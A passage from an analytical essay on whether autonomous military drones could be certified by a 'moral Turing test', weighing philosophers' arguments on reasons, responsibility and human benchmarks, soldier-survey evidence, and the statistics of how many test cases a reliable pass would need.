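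Driverless cars are another difficulty. A car whose brakes have failed may have to swerve towards one person or another, and like the drone, it can't act for moral reasons. Purves and colleagues hoped to find an objection that applied only to weapons, but they accept that this one may count against some unarmed machines too. They expect driverless cars to make fewer empirical mistakes than people, such as not seeing a cyclist, and fewer practical ones, such as braking too late. They don't expect them to make fewer moral mistakes, which are errors in weighing the considerations once the facts are known.

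Purves and colleagues argue that the lack of right reasons always counts against letting a machine make life-or-death decisions, but that other considerations can outweigh it. Those considerations could easily be strong enough for a self-driving car that prevents many crashes and hardly ever has to choose whom to hit. The objection is more serious for an autonomous drone, which chooses whom to kill every time it fires, but they say it could be outweighed even then if the drone were significantly better morally than human soldiers. Unlike an ordinary landmine, one that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose its victims, and it would do so without the right reasons. They concede that it would still be an improvement in one important way, because it would spare civilians.

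A certifier could therefore accept the whole objection and still approve the drone. The certifier would need to know how much better than a human the drone must be to make up for its lack of reasons, and Purves and colleagues don't give a figure.

### Fewer wrongful deaths

People who think only conduct matters usually begin with the victims. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who is slow and makes mistakes about the facts, so 20% of the targets he selects are morally inappropriate. A machine that can't act for moral reasons gets only 5% wrong. Over 1,000 strikes, the soldier would attack 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. It would be hard to tell the families of people killed in the soldier's 150 additional wrongful attacks that he was the better choice because he had better reasons. Whether real machines outperform real soldiers is a separate question,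 but if they did, this would be a powerful argument for using them.

MacIntosh (2021) argues in *Fire and Forget* that what matters is "meaningful moral control", meaning that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about. He thinks that if we had to choose between a bad human who would kill someone who didn't deserve it and a good robot that wouldn't, we would choose the robot.

MacIntosh's earlier *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016) also argues for a less demanding moral Turing test. We don't expect a detective to be good at selecting juries, so a machine should have to pass only the part of the test that concerns its own job. A drone that attacks convoys would have to be tested on hospitals and surrendering drivers, but not on when to break a promise to a friend. We also tolerate some mistakes from people in these jobs, so MacIntosh thinks it would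 be acceptable for machines to take over the work if they did it at least as well.

These defenders accept the third premise and the last one, that people may hand the decision to kill to a machine. They don't need the second, because they can rely on the drone's conduct alone.

The argument doesn't have to depend on adding up lives. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) defends the permissibility of killer robots within just war theory, which doesn't let an army wrong one person merely to save several others. Each patient in the hospital has their own complaint if a pilot's carelessness endangers them, and a drone that reliably held its fire would give them less to complain about.

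Risk to soldiers also matters. Bradley Strawser, who co-wrote the 2015 objection, had argued in 2010 that commanders shouldn't expose their troops to lethal risk without a good reason, which supports using remotely piloted drones in a just war. His argument gives less support to making the convoy drone autonomous, since a remote pilot is already out of danger. It would matter more if jamming made remote control impossible and the alternative was to send a crew.

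### Whose reasons count?

A defender can also say that the reasons behind the killing are those of the people who sent the drone. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that these machines inherit their goals from us. It quotes the philosopher George Lucas, who thinks morality and legality belong to the system as a whole and not just to its machine parts.

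MacIntosh compares this with ordinary military delegation. A commander who assigns a mission often can't say in advance who will die or when, and no one can stop a bullet just before it hits to reconsider. MacIntosh thinks a weapon that strikes days after someone activates it differs only in degree from one that strikes within seconds.

The comparison with a subordinate isn't quite right, because the subordinate has reasons too. If the hospital takes in evacuees an hour after the orders arrive, a good lieutenant can consider what those people's lives are worth, whereas the drone can only respond as its design and training lead it to.

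Whether a drone can act on its commander's reasons depends on the decision. If a driver surrenders, her reasons determine what the drone should do, because she already knows that soldiers who surrender must not be killed. But her reasons may not determine whether destroying two supply trucks is worth a small risk to thirty evacuees, because she may never have considered that trade-off. If the drone decides for her, it is hard to say that it acted on her reasons.

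The people behind the machine may also have bad reasons. Miller says a machine can select targets only based on the judgments of a few humans, mainly its programmers and the commanders who deploy it. He thinks Israel's military seems to have used AI targeting systems in Gaza with an extremely permissive version of proportionality that put tens of civilians at extreme risk for a single target. A drone that followed such a policy perfectly would be faithful to its commanders' reasons, but certifying it would be a terrible idea.

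### What combatants owe one another

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins try to explain what is missing without relying on soldiers' motives. They start with why soldiers are permitted to kill each other.

People normally have a right not to be killed. On this account, those who volunteer as soldiers give up part of that right by accepting that enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war may target them, and they gain the same permission in return. This agreement, which nobody literally signs, is meant to explain how soldiers on both sides can serve their countries without wronging each other. Philosophers dispute whether the two sides are morally equal, and Skerker and colleagues don't try to prove that they are. They mainly want to explain why so many people find killing by robots grotesque, although one of them admits to being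 no more averse to death by robot than to death by terrorist.

Skerker and colleagues argue that soldiers can permit an enemy to kill them only if that enemy can have duties in return. The enemy must be able to recognise other people's rights, restrain their own aims accordingly, and understand the value of human life. Skerker and colleagues don't think a machine can understand this value, because it has no life of its own to value and can't fear losing it. They also argue that an officer can't transfer her permission to kill to a drone, just as an accountant with permission to see a client's confidential documents can't send them to another firm.

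So they reject the last premise, that people may hand the decision to kill to a machine. They also avoid the problem of soldiers with bad motives, because their account requires soldiers to have the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not they use it.

On Skerker and colleagues' view, a bored pilot who fires the missile at the convoy without thinking about the drivers doesn't wrong them, because he follows the rules and could have thought about their lives. But if the drone fires the same missile at the same moment, the officer who sent it does wrong them. Skerker and colleagues would say that the two strikes are different actions with the same effects, but it's not obvious why that difference should matter to the drivers.

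One objection Skerker and colleagues consider is a dilemma. If the drone is too simple to follow the rules of war, it's just a tool, and the officer is the one who kills. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers could give it permission. In reply, they argue that a machine could be somewhere in between. It might follow the rules better than people because it makes fewer empirical and practical mistakes, and still not understand what a life is worth.

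That reply seems right, but Skerker and colleagues also need to show that the officer who sends the drone isn't targeting the drivers herself. Her side marked out the kill zone and authorised attacks on small enemy convoys inside it, so it is quite natural to say she targeted this convoy. It would be much less natural if the drone had spent three weeks searching a province for anyone it classified as a fighter. So even if they are right about permission, their objection is stronger when the drone has more freedom to choose its victims.

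Another problem is that the imagined agreement is supposed to benefit soldiers on both sides, and soldiers choosing the rules in advance might well prefer to face drones that never shoot people who surrender, rather than pilots who occasionally do. Skerker and colleagues can insist that a machine can't receive permission to kill, even if soldiers want to give it. But then the soldiers' interests no longer support their conclusion, which depends entirely on the claim that only duty-bearers can receive that permission. They also leave open whether the benefits of autonomous weapons could outweigh the wrong.

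*Virtues and Rules in War* (Rebera and Wood, 2025) describes another account of why soldiers may kill. On this contentious but widely held view, combatants may harm each other because each side puts the other at risk. If the individual attacker has to be at risk, this is as much a problem for a pilot in a distant control room as for the drone.

### Someone to answer for the dead

Some critics say that death by machine violates human dignity. MacIntosh replies that villagers about to be overrun would surely switch on an automatic sentry gun, and that a prisoner facing a slow beheading would prefer a quick death by robot. He also thinks a machine might be easier to face than a person who could show mercy and refuses to. These examples show that death by robot can be the lesser evil, though it may still be bad. MacIntosh thinks his case for using the weapons holds either way. *Human Dignity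 and Autonomous Robotics* suggests that precise weapons could even spare people long and degrading deaths. The convoy's drivers wouldn't benefit from this, because the pilot's missile is just as precise as the drone's.

Anne Gerdes, who co-wrote the work on moral Turing tests and branching time, connects dignity with responsibility instead. She allows that people and machines might share responsibility in some settings, but not in war, because acknowledging the victims' dignity requires being able to hold individuals responsible, and a robot can't take their place. In *The Role of Phronēsis in Robot Ethics*, she argues that even a robot that behaved as if it had practical wisdom wouldn't be an ethical agent. Her view limits the last premise by allowing people to hand over the decision to kill only if some person remains responsible for it.

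Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody would be responsible for a choice the machine made, because it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and pointless to blame the machine. Purves and Jenkins replied that if a machine never made mistakes, it would be hard to see why it mattered that nobody could be blamed for them. But Gerdes's point doesn't depend only on mistakes. Although the strike on the convoy was lawful, the drivers' families could still reasonably want someone to say that she ordered it and explain why.

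Several authors think a human will usually be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, says that in almost every case some human is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether these weapons inflict harm. Miller argues that commanders and politicians who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are responsible if they use it and it kills the wrong people. Its designers, manufacturers and operators can share the responsibility.

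Miller also thinks control comes in degrees. Control is greater when the weapon doesn't learn during the mission, carries a small payload, flies only a few kilometres and operates where civilians left long ago. The convoy case fails the last condition because of the hospital and the apartments. Even under good conditions, he would prohibit weapons that no human can stop and permit only some of those with a human supervisor who can intervene. So he rejects the last premise for a drone that nobody can call off, however well it has behaved in tests. MacIntosh objects that waiting for a possible veto can slow a weapon down and lead to worse outcomes, but this objection is weak here because the drone follows the trucks for several minutes anyway.

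Test results affect what an officer can fairly be held responsible for, though they can't make anyone responsible. Suppose the drone mistakes an ambulance for a supply truck and destroys it. If the certificate stated that the drone misidentifies one ambulance in fifty at dusk, and the officer sent it to a hospital road at dusk, she bears much of the blame. If the certificate stated only that the drone had passed a moral Turing test, much of the blame belongs to whoever signed it.

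## Is the conduct of human soldiers the right pass mark?

A drone that passes a moral Turing test has done as well as some group of humans, so the result means little until we know which humans. The fourth premise in the argument for certification is that this group sets a high enough standard. Defenders of autonomous weapons usually choose soldiers for the comparison.

The comparison with soldiers entered the debate largely through Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who co-wrote the convoy scenario. In research for the US Army, he asked whether robots could behave better in war than human soldiers, not whether they could behave perfectly. He argued in *Ethical Robots in Warfare* (2009) that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers. He also expected armies to give robots more authority to fire, because remote operators would often have too little time to decide.

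### Why a machine might behave better

Arkin's first reason is that a machine doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a car speeding towards a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether to shoot, and may die if he waits. A robot can wait, because losing it would cost only money. It would also lack the fear and anger that lead some soldiers to commit crimes.

Arkin thinks robots could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already believe. This may partly explain why the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also expects robots to have better sensors and to combine information faster. A robot that reported crimes might deter the soldiers around it from committing them.

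Arkin presented all this as a hypothesis. His 2010 paper, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, admits that "daunting problems" remain, including how to tell combatants from civilians.

His argument also works better for some causes of war crimes than for others. He lists revenge, immaturity and pleasure in killing, and a drone would have none of these. But he also lists unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. A commander who wants a high body count can get it from a drone by changing its settings, and a drone can't feel the shock that a human soldier might feel at such an order.

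Some of what Arkin counts as human failings may save lives. He cites a study of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, in which only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have questioned these figures. If they are roughly right, many soldiers were reluctant to kill, which is a problem for an army but not obviously a moral fault. Sharkey (2012) describes fear of being killed and resistance to killing as two obstacles that weapons fired from a distance avoid. An autonomous drone has neither, so removing the risk of panic also removes the chance that pity will make it hesitate.

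### What American troops in Iraq reported

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers came from a survey by the Army's Mental Health Advisory Team IV. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the Army Surgeon General's office set up the team at the request of the commander in Iraq, and it worked there from 28 August to 3 October 2006. Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, reports that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and held focus groups. The team mainly studied mental health, but for the first time the survey included questions about ethics, to help the military improve its training.

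The table shows some of the results that Arkin quotes. It gives the share who agreed that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing someone, whereas Arkin gives the share who did not agree.

| Statement | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
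| I would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| I faced ethical situations in which I didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Well over a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life or to get important information, and 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants. Those who were very angry, had seen a lot of combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

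The philosopher Don Howard defends Arkin's argument in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* (2023) and calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted in this survey "staggering". But "mistreated" in the survey meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. These acts are wrong and may be crimes, but the 10% figure doesn't count killings of civilians.

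The attitudes are worrying, but people often don't act on them. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official who said that the troops with these thoughts had not mistreated anyone. That is hard to reconcile with the 10% who said they had mistreated someone, though most of those who approved of torture had presumably never tortured anybody.

The answers may partly reflect what these troops had been through. According to the Sun Journal, 62% of the soldiers and 66% of the Marines knew someone who had been seriously injured or killed, or had seen a team member become a casualty. Troops in a quieter war might have given better answers. On the other hand, respondents had reasons to hide what they had done, and each decided what counted as "necessary". The published figures also disagree. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during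 combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) report that 44% of the soldiers in the 2006 survey would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, whereas Arkin's figures imply 55%. The two sources may have treated unanswered questions differently.

For a certifier, the biggest problem is that the survey counted soldiers rather than decisions. Suppose that one soldier in ten mistreated one civilian during a deployment, and that each soldier dealt with civilians 500 times. Then one encounter in 5,000 involved mistreatment. A robot that mistreated civilians in 1% of encounters would be fifty times worse than the soldiers, though it would look ten times better if its 1% were compared with the 10% of soldiers who mistreated someone.

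The survey is good evidence that soldiers' conduct could be better. It can't set a pass mark for the drone, because its questions didn't cover how often pilots attack convoys they should have left alone.

### The Arkin test and the Moral Military Turing Test

George Lucas, a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Academy, turned Arkin's comparison into a test in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013). A machine passes the Arkin test if it complies with the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a military's own orders about when its forces may fire) at least as reliably and consistently as humans do in similar circumstances. An army may then use the machine alongside soldiers or instead of them.

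Lucas compares this demand with Turing's test, because a machine meets it once its behaviour is indistinguishable from a human's. But doing better than a human also counts as passing, so a drone wouldn't fail for being more careful than a human. Testers have to set numerical benchmarks in advance for human performance under the conditions in which the army expects to use the machine, and then measure whether the machine meets them, rather than have judges decide.

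Lucas thinks these machines need to be safe, reliable and lawful, but that "we neither want nor need" them to be ethical. He doesn't think that passing the test shows moral judgment. His view avoids arguments about whether a drone acts for the right reasons, but it makes the test depend on how well people can measure compliance with the law. This is much harder for the rule of proportionality than for the rule of distinction.

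Passing can also create a duty to use the machine. Lucas says that using it becomes morally required if it is expected both to reduce the risk to one's own people and to comply better with the law. The convoy drone wouldn't meet the first condition if it replaced a remote pilot, who is already safe. But he also says that forces must use whichever available means are expected to comply most closely with the law, so he might still require the drone if it were the best option by that measure.

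He also says that nobody may delegate the decision to attack to a machine without human oversight. So even a drone with a perfect score on the Arkin test wouldn't be allowed to hunt convoys unsupervised.

In *Ethical Issues Concerning Lethal Autonomous Robots in Warfare*, Gerdes (2014) proposes a Moral Military Turing Test, which applies the moral Turing test to robots in war. She uses it to discuss how engineers might program a machine to behave morally, rather than as a procedure for approving weapons. She thinks the most promising design combines built-in moral rules with a system that adapts through experience. But she doubts that any computer can have practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for.

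Lucas would be satisfied if the drone's record of compliance matched a pilot's, whereas Gerdes asks about the judgment behind the record. Even good judgment wouldn't be enough for her, because she thinks a person must be responsible for killing in war.

### Which human?

Neither "as well as a human" nor "in similar circumstances" settles whom the drone has to match. There are at least four candidates.

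The least demanding pass mark is the average soldier's conduct. Howard says we should require only that autonomous weapons perform above this level. The average can change quickly, though, as Warner and colleagues found when they assessed an ethics training programme in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, officers showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed with their troops what the characters should have done.

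Before the training, 13.6% of the 397 soldiers surveyed said they had needlessly damaged or destroyed private property. About three months after it, 5.0% of a second sample of 421 said so. The share who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person rose from 42% to 64%. Fewer soldiers also reported hitting or kicking noncombatants, but that change could have been due to chance.

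Warner and colleagues had no untrained control group, and soldiers who had just heard their officers' views on ethics may have been more careful about what they wrote down. Even so, the improvement was large for an afternoon's training. If a drone damaged property needlessly at a rate between the two figures, the same drone would have done better than these soldiers in August 2007 and worse than them the following spring. If an army can improve its soldiers' conduct with so little training, it should compare the drone with well-trained soldiers.

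The reasonable military commander is a different sort of benchmark. Lawyers often judge proportionality by asking what such a commander, knowing what was known at the time, would have decided. Most real commanders could be unreasonable, so testers can't find the standard by surveying them and averaging their answers. They need people to judge which decisions a reasonable commander could have made, and in hard cases there may be several.

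The word "reasonable" is itself vague. Schieman (2024), a philosopher at the US military academy at West Point, points out in *LAWS and the Law* that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. This rule could be very restrictive or restrict hardly anything, depending on how strictly we interpret "reasonable". Schieman adds that what counts as reasonable may differ between communities.

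The last candidate is a remote operator who sees the same video as the drone. This comparison removes several of Arkin's reasons for expecting the machine to do better, because the operator isn't in danger either and has the same sensors. The drone may still be faster, and it doesn't get bored or angry.

Writers disagree about how well remote operators behave. Arkin worries about "numbed killing", in which distance lets people forget they are killing human beings. Howard replies that operators often watch a target for hours and see the person's family, so they know far more about the people they kill than an artillery officer does. He thinks this helps explain their high reported rates of post-traumatic stress. He also repeats a student's suggestion that if remote killing dehumanizes the operator, the solution might be to remove the operator.

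### The convoy under four benchmarks

Suppose testers create 10,000 simulated versions of the convoy mission and count the wrongful strikes, meaning attacks that should not have happened given what was actually on the road. The drone makes 300. It also stops about as many convoys as the humans do, which matters because a drone that never fired would make no wrongful strikes.

An average officer on the ground, under fire from the convoy's escorts, calls in 600 wrongful strikes. If training reduced this by the same proportion as it reduced reported property damage in Iraq, a well-trained officer would call in about 220. A remote pilot watching the drone's video makes 310. For the last benchmark, a panel of military lawyers reviews the drone's 300 wrongful strikes and finds that a reasonable commander could have made 180 of these mistakes, such as failing to realise that a covered truck was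 carrying wounded soldiers, but not the other 120.

| Benchmark | Result for comparison | Verdict on the drone's 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Average officer under fire | 600 wrongful strikes | Clearly better |
| Well-trained officer under fire | About 220 | Worse |
| Remote pilot with the same video | 310 | No clear difference |
| Reasonable commander | No unreasonable strikes | Fails on 120 strikes |

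These numbers are invented, but they show how a manufacturer could get its drone certified by choosing which human it is compared with. A certifier who wants to know whether the drone would reduce harm should compare it with whoever would otherwise do the job, in this case the remote pilot.

### Better than soldiers and still wrong

Arkin himself quotes the philosopher Martin Cook, who says that we know the moral standard for war and that people fall short of it "with depressing regularity". If so, we shouldn't use people's actual conduct as the standard. Using actual conduct would also give the worst armies the easiest test. An army whose soldiers often shot prisoners could certify a drone that sometimes did, while a more disciplined army would have to reject it.

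Comparing someone with others is also a poor way to judge whether they met a legal duty. A drunk driver who runs someone over can't defend herself by showing that other drunk drivers run over more people. If the drone could feasibly have waited until the trucks had passed the hospital, it should have waited, even if most pilots would have fired. So Lucas goes too far when he says that a machine meets the requirements of law by complying as reliably as humans do.

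A defender can reply that deciding whether to field a weapon is different from judging a particular attack. Armies send soldiers to war knowing that a few will commit crimes, and having an army is still legal. Fielding a drone that will occasionally go wrong may be equally acceptable. I would put this more cautiously than Lucas does. The comparison with soldiers can help to justify sending the drone, but it can't excuse what the drone does afterwards.

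Defenders of autonomous weapons don't have to rely on comparisons with soldiers. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, Müller opposes a ban on these weapons but wants them to meet special technical standards of reliability for distinction and proportionality. Fixed standards like these wouldn't become easier to meet when soldiers behaved badly.

A lower total can also hide new kinds of wrongful strike. Suppose 50 of the drone's 300 wrongful strikes hit ambulances whose red crosses were covered in dust, a mistake that no human pilot made. The drone still kills fewer people wrongly than the average officer, but ambulance crews face a new danger. Every drone running the same software might share this fault. Certifiers therefore need to know what kinds of wrongful strikes the drone makes, as well as how many.

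### Breaking a rule and never having learned it

Schieman explains why a machine's mistakes might differ from a soldier's. Soldiers who break the laws of war nearly always understand what the law requires, and he thinks people underestimate how impressive that understanding is.

One difficulty is that laws come in many forms. Some are specific instructions, others are broad principles, and some permit things that others restrict. Many also depend on vague words such as "proportionate" and "necessary". Finally, soldiers have to apply the rules together. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent, but insurgents often use unmarked civilian vehicles to collect their wounded and sometimes to recover weapons. Rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, even ones that seem to be being used for medical care. If one of the convoy's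 trucks is unmarked but full of stretchers, the drone has to determine how these rules fit together and what they are for.

Schieman considers the reply that only compliance matters, so a machine could learn lawful behaviour from examples without representing the law. He has some sympathy with this, but he worries that the machine would learn something close to the rule against targeting civilians rather than the rule itself, and that nobody could tell the difference until it met an unusual case.

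He wrote this when ChatGPT was new, and AI systems have since become much better at handling unfamiliar tasks, but his distinction still matters for the pass mark. If a soldier kicks a prisoner out of anger, his officers can remind him of a rule he already knows. A drone that fires on stretchers because it learned slightly the wrong rule may do so every time it sees something similar, and testers won't discover this by comparing its record with soldiers' unless the tests included stretchers.

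Howard is more optimistic about learning. He accepts that nobody can write a rule for every situation, and wants to supplement Arkin's fixed rules with moral habits that a machine learns much as children do. Arkin objects that operators couldn't reliably predict what such a machine would do or get it to justify its choices. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that their justifications are often rationalisations.

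This reply shows that we shouldn't demand perfect explanations, but it relies too heavily on the human benchmark. People's poor explanations are a reason to want better ones from a machine whose mistakes we understand less well. Howard is more convincing when he says that the difficulty depends on the task. A missile fired at a marked-off area of a battlefield may need only to tell tanks from passenger vehicles, whereas an armed robot at a checkpoint has to make much finer distinctions.

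### A human and a machine together

An army could also have a human and a machine work together instead of choosing between them. The software would warn the pilot about hospitals, and the pilot would decide whether to fire.

One of Howard's own examples supports this. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard argues that a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired, because its software would have contained the coordinates of protected buildings and blocked the attack. But the same software could have warned a human crew. The US military's investigation also found that the crew had taken off without the list of places they mustn't strike. A drone launched without that list might have attacked too, unless it recognised the building as a hospital.

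In the convoy example, suppose the missile launches only if both the pilot and the drone's software approve. The pilot alone would make 310 wrongful strikes in 10,000 missions, and the drone alone would make 300. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve the same wrongful strike only about nine times (10,000 × 0.031 × 0.030). If the pilot also made every mistake the drone made, the pair would still make 300. The true figure would probably be in between, because they watch the same video and the same cloud of dust can fool them both.

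The pilot and the software together would also miss some lawful targets, since either could block a strike. And a pilot used to the software being right might start approving whatever it recommended, so the second check would add little. But when such a team is available, showing that the software does better than a lone human isn't enough to justify removing the human. Lucas's own precept about using the most compliant means available seems to require testing the team as well.

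### The cost of waiting for something better

People who think the human pass mark is high enough can argue that a higher one would lead to more deaths. An army that keeps its average officers for another 10,000 missions while engineers improve the drone will make 300 extra wrongful strikes. Arkin thinks reducing civilian deaths would be a significant humanitarian achievement even if the machines remained imperfect. Umbrello and De Bellis go further and conclude that ethical autonomous weapons should replace humans in war, partly because human behaviour is so volatile.

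This is a strong reply to anyone who insists on perfection, but it assumes that the number of strikes stays the same. Arkin lists the worry that robots will make it easier to go to war because fewer soldiers will be at risk. If commanders ordered 30,000 strikes instead of 10,000 because they had the drone, the drone would make 900 wrongful strikes, more than the officers' 600.

It also assumes that the officers under fire are the real alternative to the drone. They might be if, for example, the enemy had jammed the link to every remote pilot. But if the link works, the army can keep using the remote pilot, whose record is about as good as the drone's. Waiting for a better drone would then lead to few extra deaths, if any.

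## How much testing would a reliable pass require?

The fifth premise in the argument for certification is that the test covered enough cases, and that they were close enough to real missions. Even if the test compares the drone with the right human, it is no use if it is too small to show a difference between them or too unlike combat for the difference to matter. We can calculate how many cases are enough under ideal conditions, and the number depends on what a pass has to prove.

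### Passing because the test was too small

Suppose a panel in the original moral Turing test makes 20 judgments about which agent is the machine, each on a new pair of actions. Judges who were guessing would get about ten right, but they would sometimes get 12 or 13 by luck. By the usual convention, testers conclude that the judges aren't guessing only if they reach a score that guessers would reach less than 5% of the time. Guessers would get 14 or more right 5.8% of the time and 15 or more right 2.1% of the time, so the judges need at least 15.

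Now suppose the judges can tell the drone from a pilot only slightly better than chance, and are right 60% of the time. On average they would get 12 out of 20 right. They would get 15 or more only about 13% of the time, so the drone would pass the other 87%.

Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference the power of a test, and the power here is 13%. A common target is 80%, and this formula gives the number of judgments needed to reach it:

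n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve. They set the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the risk of missing a real difference at 20%. The square roots measure how much a single judgment varies, first if the judges are guessing and then if they are right 60% of the time. The denominator is the difference the testers want to detect. Because the whole expression is squared, smaller differences take many more judgments to detect, about 617 if the judges are right only 55% of the time.

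Under this rule, a manufacturer who wants a pass should hire as few judges as possible. A better rule would make the manufacturer show that judges *can't* reach 60%, which would give it a reason to pay for a bigger test. With 20 judgments, a machine would pass only if the judges got no more than seven right, and even a perfectly humanlike machine would pass only 13% of the time. With about 151 judgments, it would pass 80% of the time.

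The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent. Aharoni and colleagues' 286 participants made nearly 3,000 comparisons, but these covered only ten of GPT-4's answers, so they provide little evidence of what an eleventh would be like. When testing a weapon, the number of different situations matters more than the number of judges.

### Three hundred trials without a failure

A certifier who vetoes a drone for grave wrongs, such as shooting people who are surrendering, needs to know how often the drone commits them.

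Suppose testers put the drone in *n* independent situations where an enemy soldier surrenders, and it never fires. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. It therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below one in 1,000.

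The 100 simulated missions that were enough to compare scoring rules would be far too few for a reliable pass. Even if the drone made no mistakes in them, its failure rate could still be 3%, and that assumes somebody surrendered in every mission. If soldiers surrendered in only ten, the drone might still shoot about a quarter of those who surrender.

One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the testers would need about 470 trials instead of 300 to show that the rate is below 1%. They also can't let the manufacturer keep trying until it gets a clean run. A drone that shoots 1% of surrendering soldiers has about a 5% chance of shooting none in 300 trials. If a manufacturer submits 20 versions that are all this bad, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

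### As good as a pilot, within a margin

For more ordinary mistakes, which pilots also make, the certifier wants to know whether the drone is worse than the pilots. No finite test can rule out that the drone is slightly worse, so testers have to choose a margin and show that it isn't worse by more than that. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to compare a new drug with an established one.

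Suppose pilots make the wrong decision in 5% of cases, the drone is in fact equally good, and the certifier will accept a drone that is up to one percentage point worse. The number of cases needed for each group, with the same 5% and 20% risks of error as before, is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.01² ≈ 5,900

Each product in the middle is an error rate multiplied by a success rate, which measures how much one case varies. One product is for the drone and the other is for the pilots. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

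| Pilots' error rate | Drone's true error rate | Margin | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1 point | 5,900 |
| 5% | 4% | 1 point | 1,300 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.5 points | 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.02 points | 309,000 |

A drone that is clearly better than the pilots needs a much smaller test to show it. But the last row, where mistakes are rare, is the most worrying, because the worst mistakes usually are rare. The margin is a fifth of the pilots' error rate, as in the first row, but the test has to be more than fifty times larger.

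Choosing the margin is also a moral decision. If every wrong decision is a wrongful strike, a margin of one percentage point means accepting up to 100 more wrongful strikes in every 10,000 missions. The invented comparison between a drone with 300 wrongful strikes and a remote pilot with 310, each in 10,000 missions, would be well within that margin, because it would show with 95% confidence that the drone makes at most about 30 more than the pilot per 10,000 missions.

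### How many miles driverless cars needed

Makers of driverless cars faced the same statistical problem a decade ago. By 2016, Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, calculated how many miles would be enough. American roads had 1.09 crash deaths per 100 million miles, so by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing with 80% power that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

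Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't establish the cars' safety just by test-driving them before they went on sale. Ten years later, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has nearly reached the smallest of these figures. Waymo reports 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It could show this without driving billions of miles because the difference was so large and serious injuries are much more common than deaths.

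*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of an earlier part of the record. Over about 50 million miles, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police than human drivers did. The reduction was 71% in Los Angeles but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. A drone's record could vary as much from one province to another.

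This is an encouraging precedent for people who think machines can be shown to be reliable, but Waymo collected most of its evidence by carrying passengers on public roads. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) thought widespread deployment would be the true test, and calculated that 10,000 cars could drive as far in six weeks as 100 cars could in more than 12 years. An army could learn just as quickly by fielding thousands of drones. But the people at risk would mostly be civilians in another country, who would have no say in the experiment and, unlike people in Phoenix, might not benefit even if it succeeded.

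Crashes are also much easier to count than wrongful strikes. Even so, the IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies hadn't published how far their cars drove. Armies are secretive about how many strikes they carry out, and after a strike behind enemy lines, it may not be safe for anyone to visit the site and find out who died.

### Why combat is harder than the formulas assume

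All these formulas treat the test cases as a random sample of the cases the drone will meet later, which is rarely true for a weapon.

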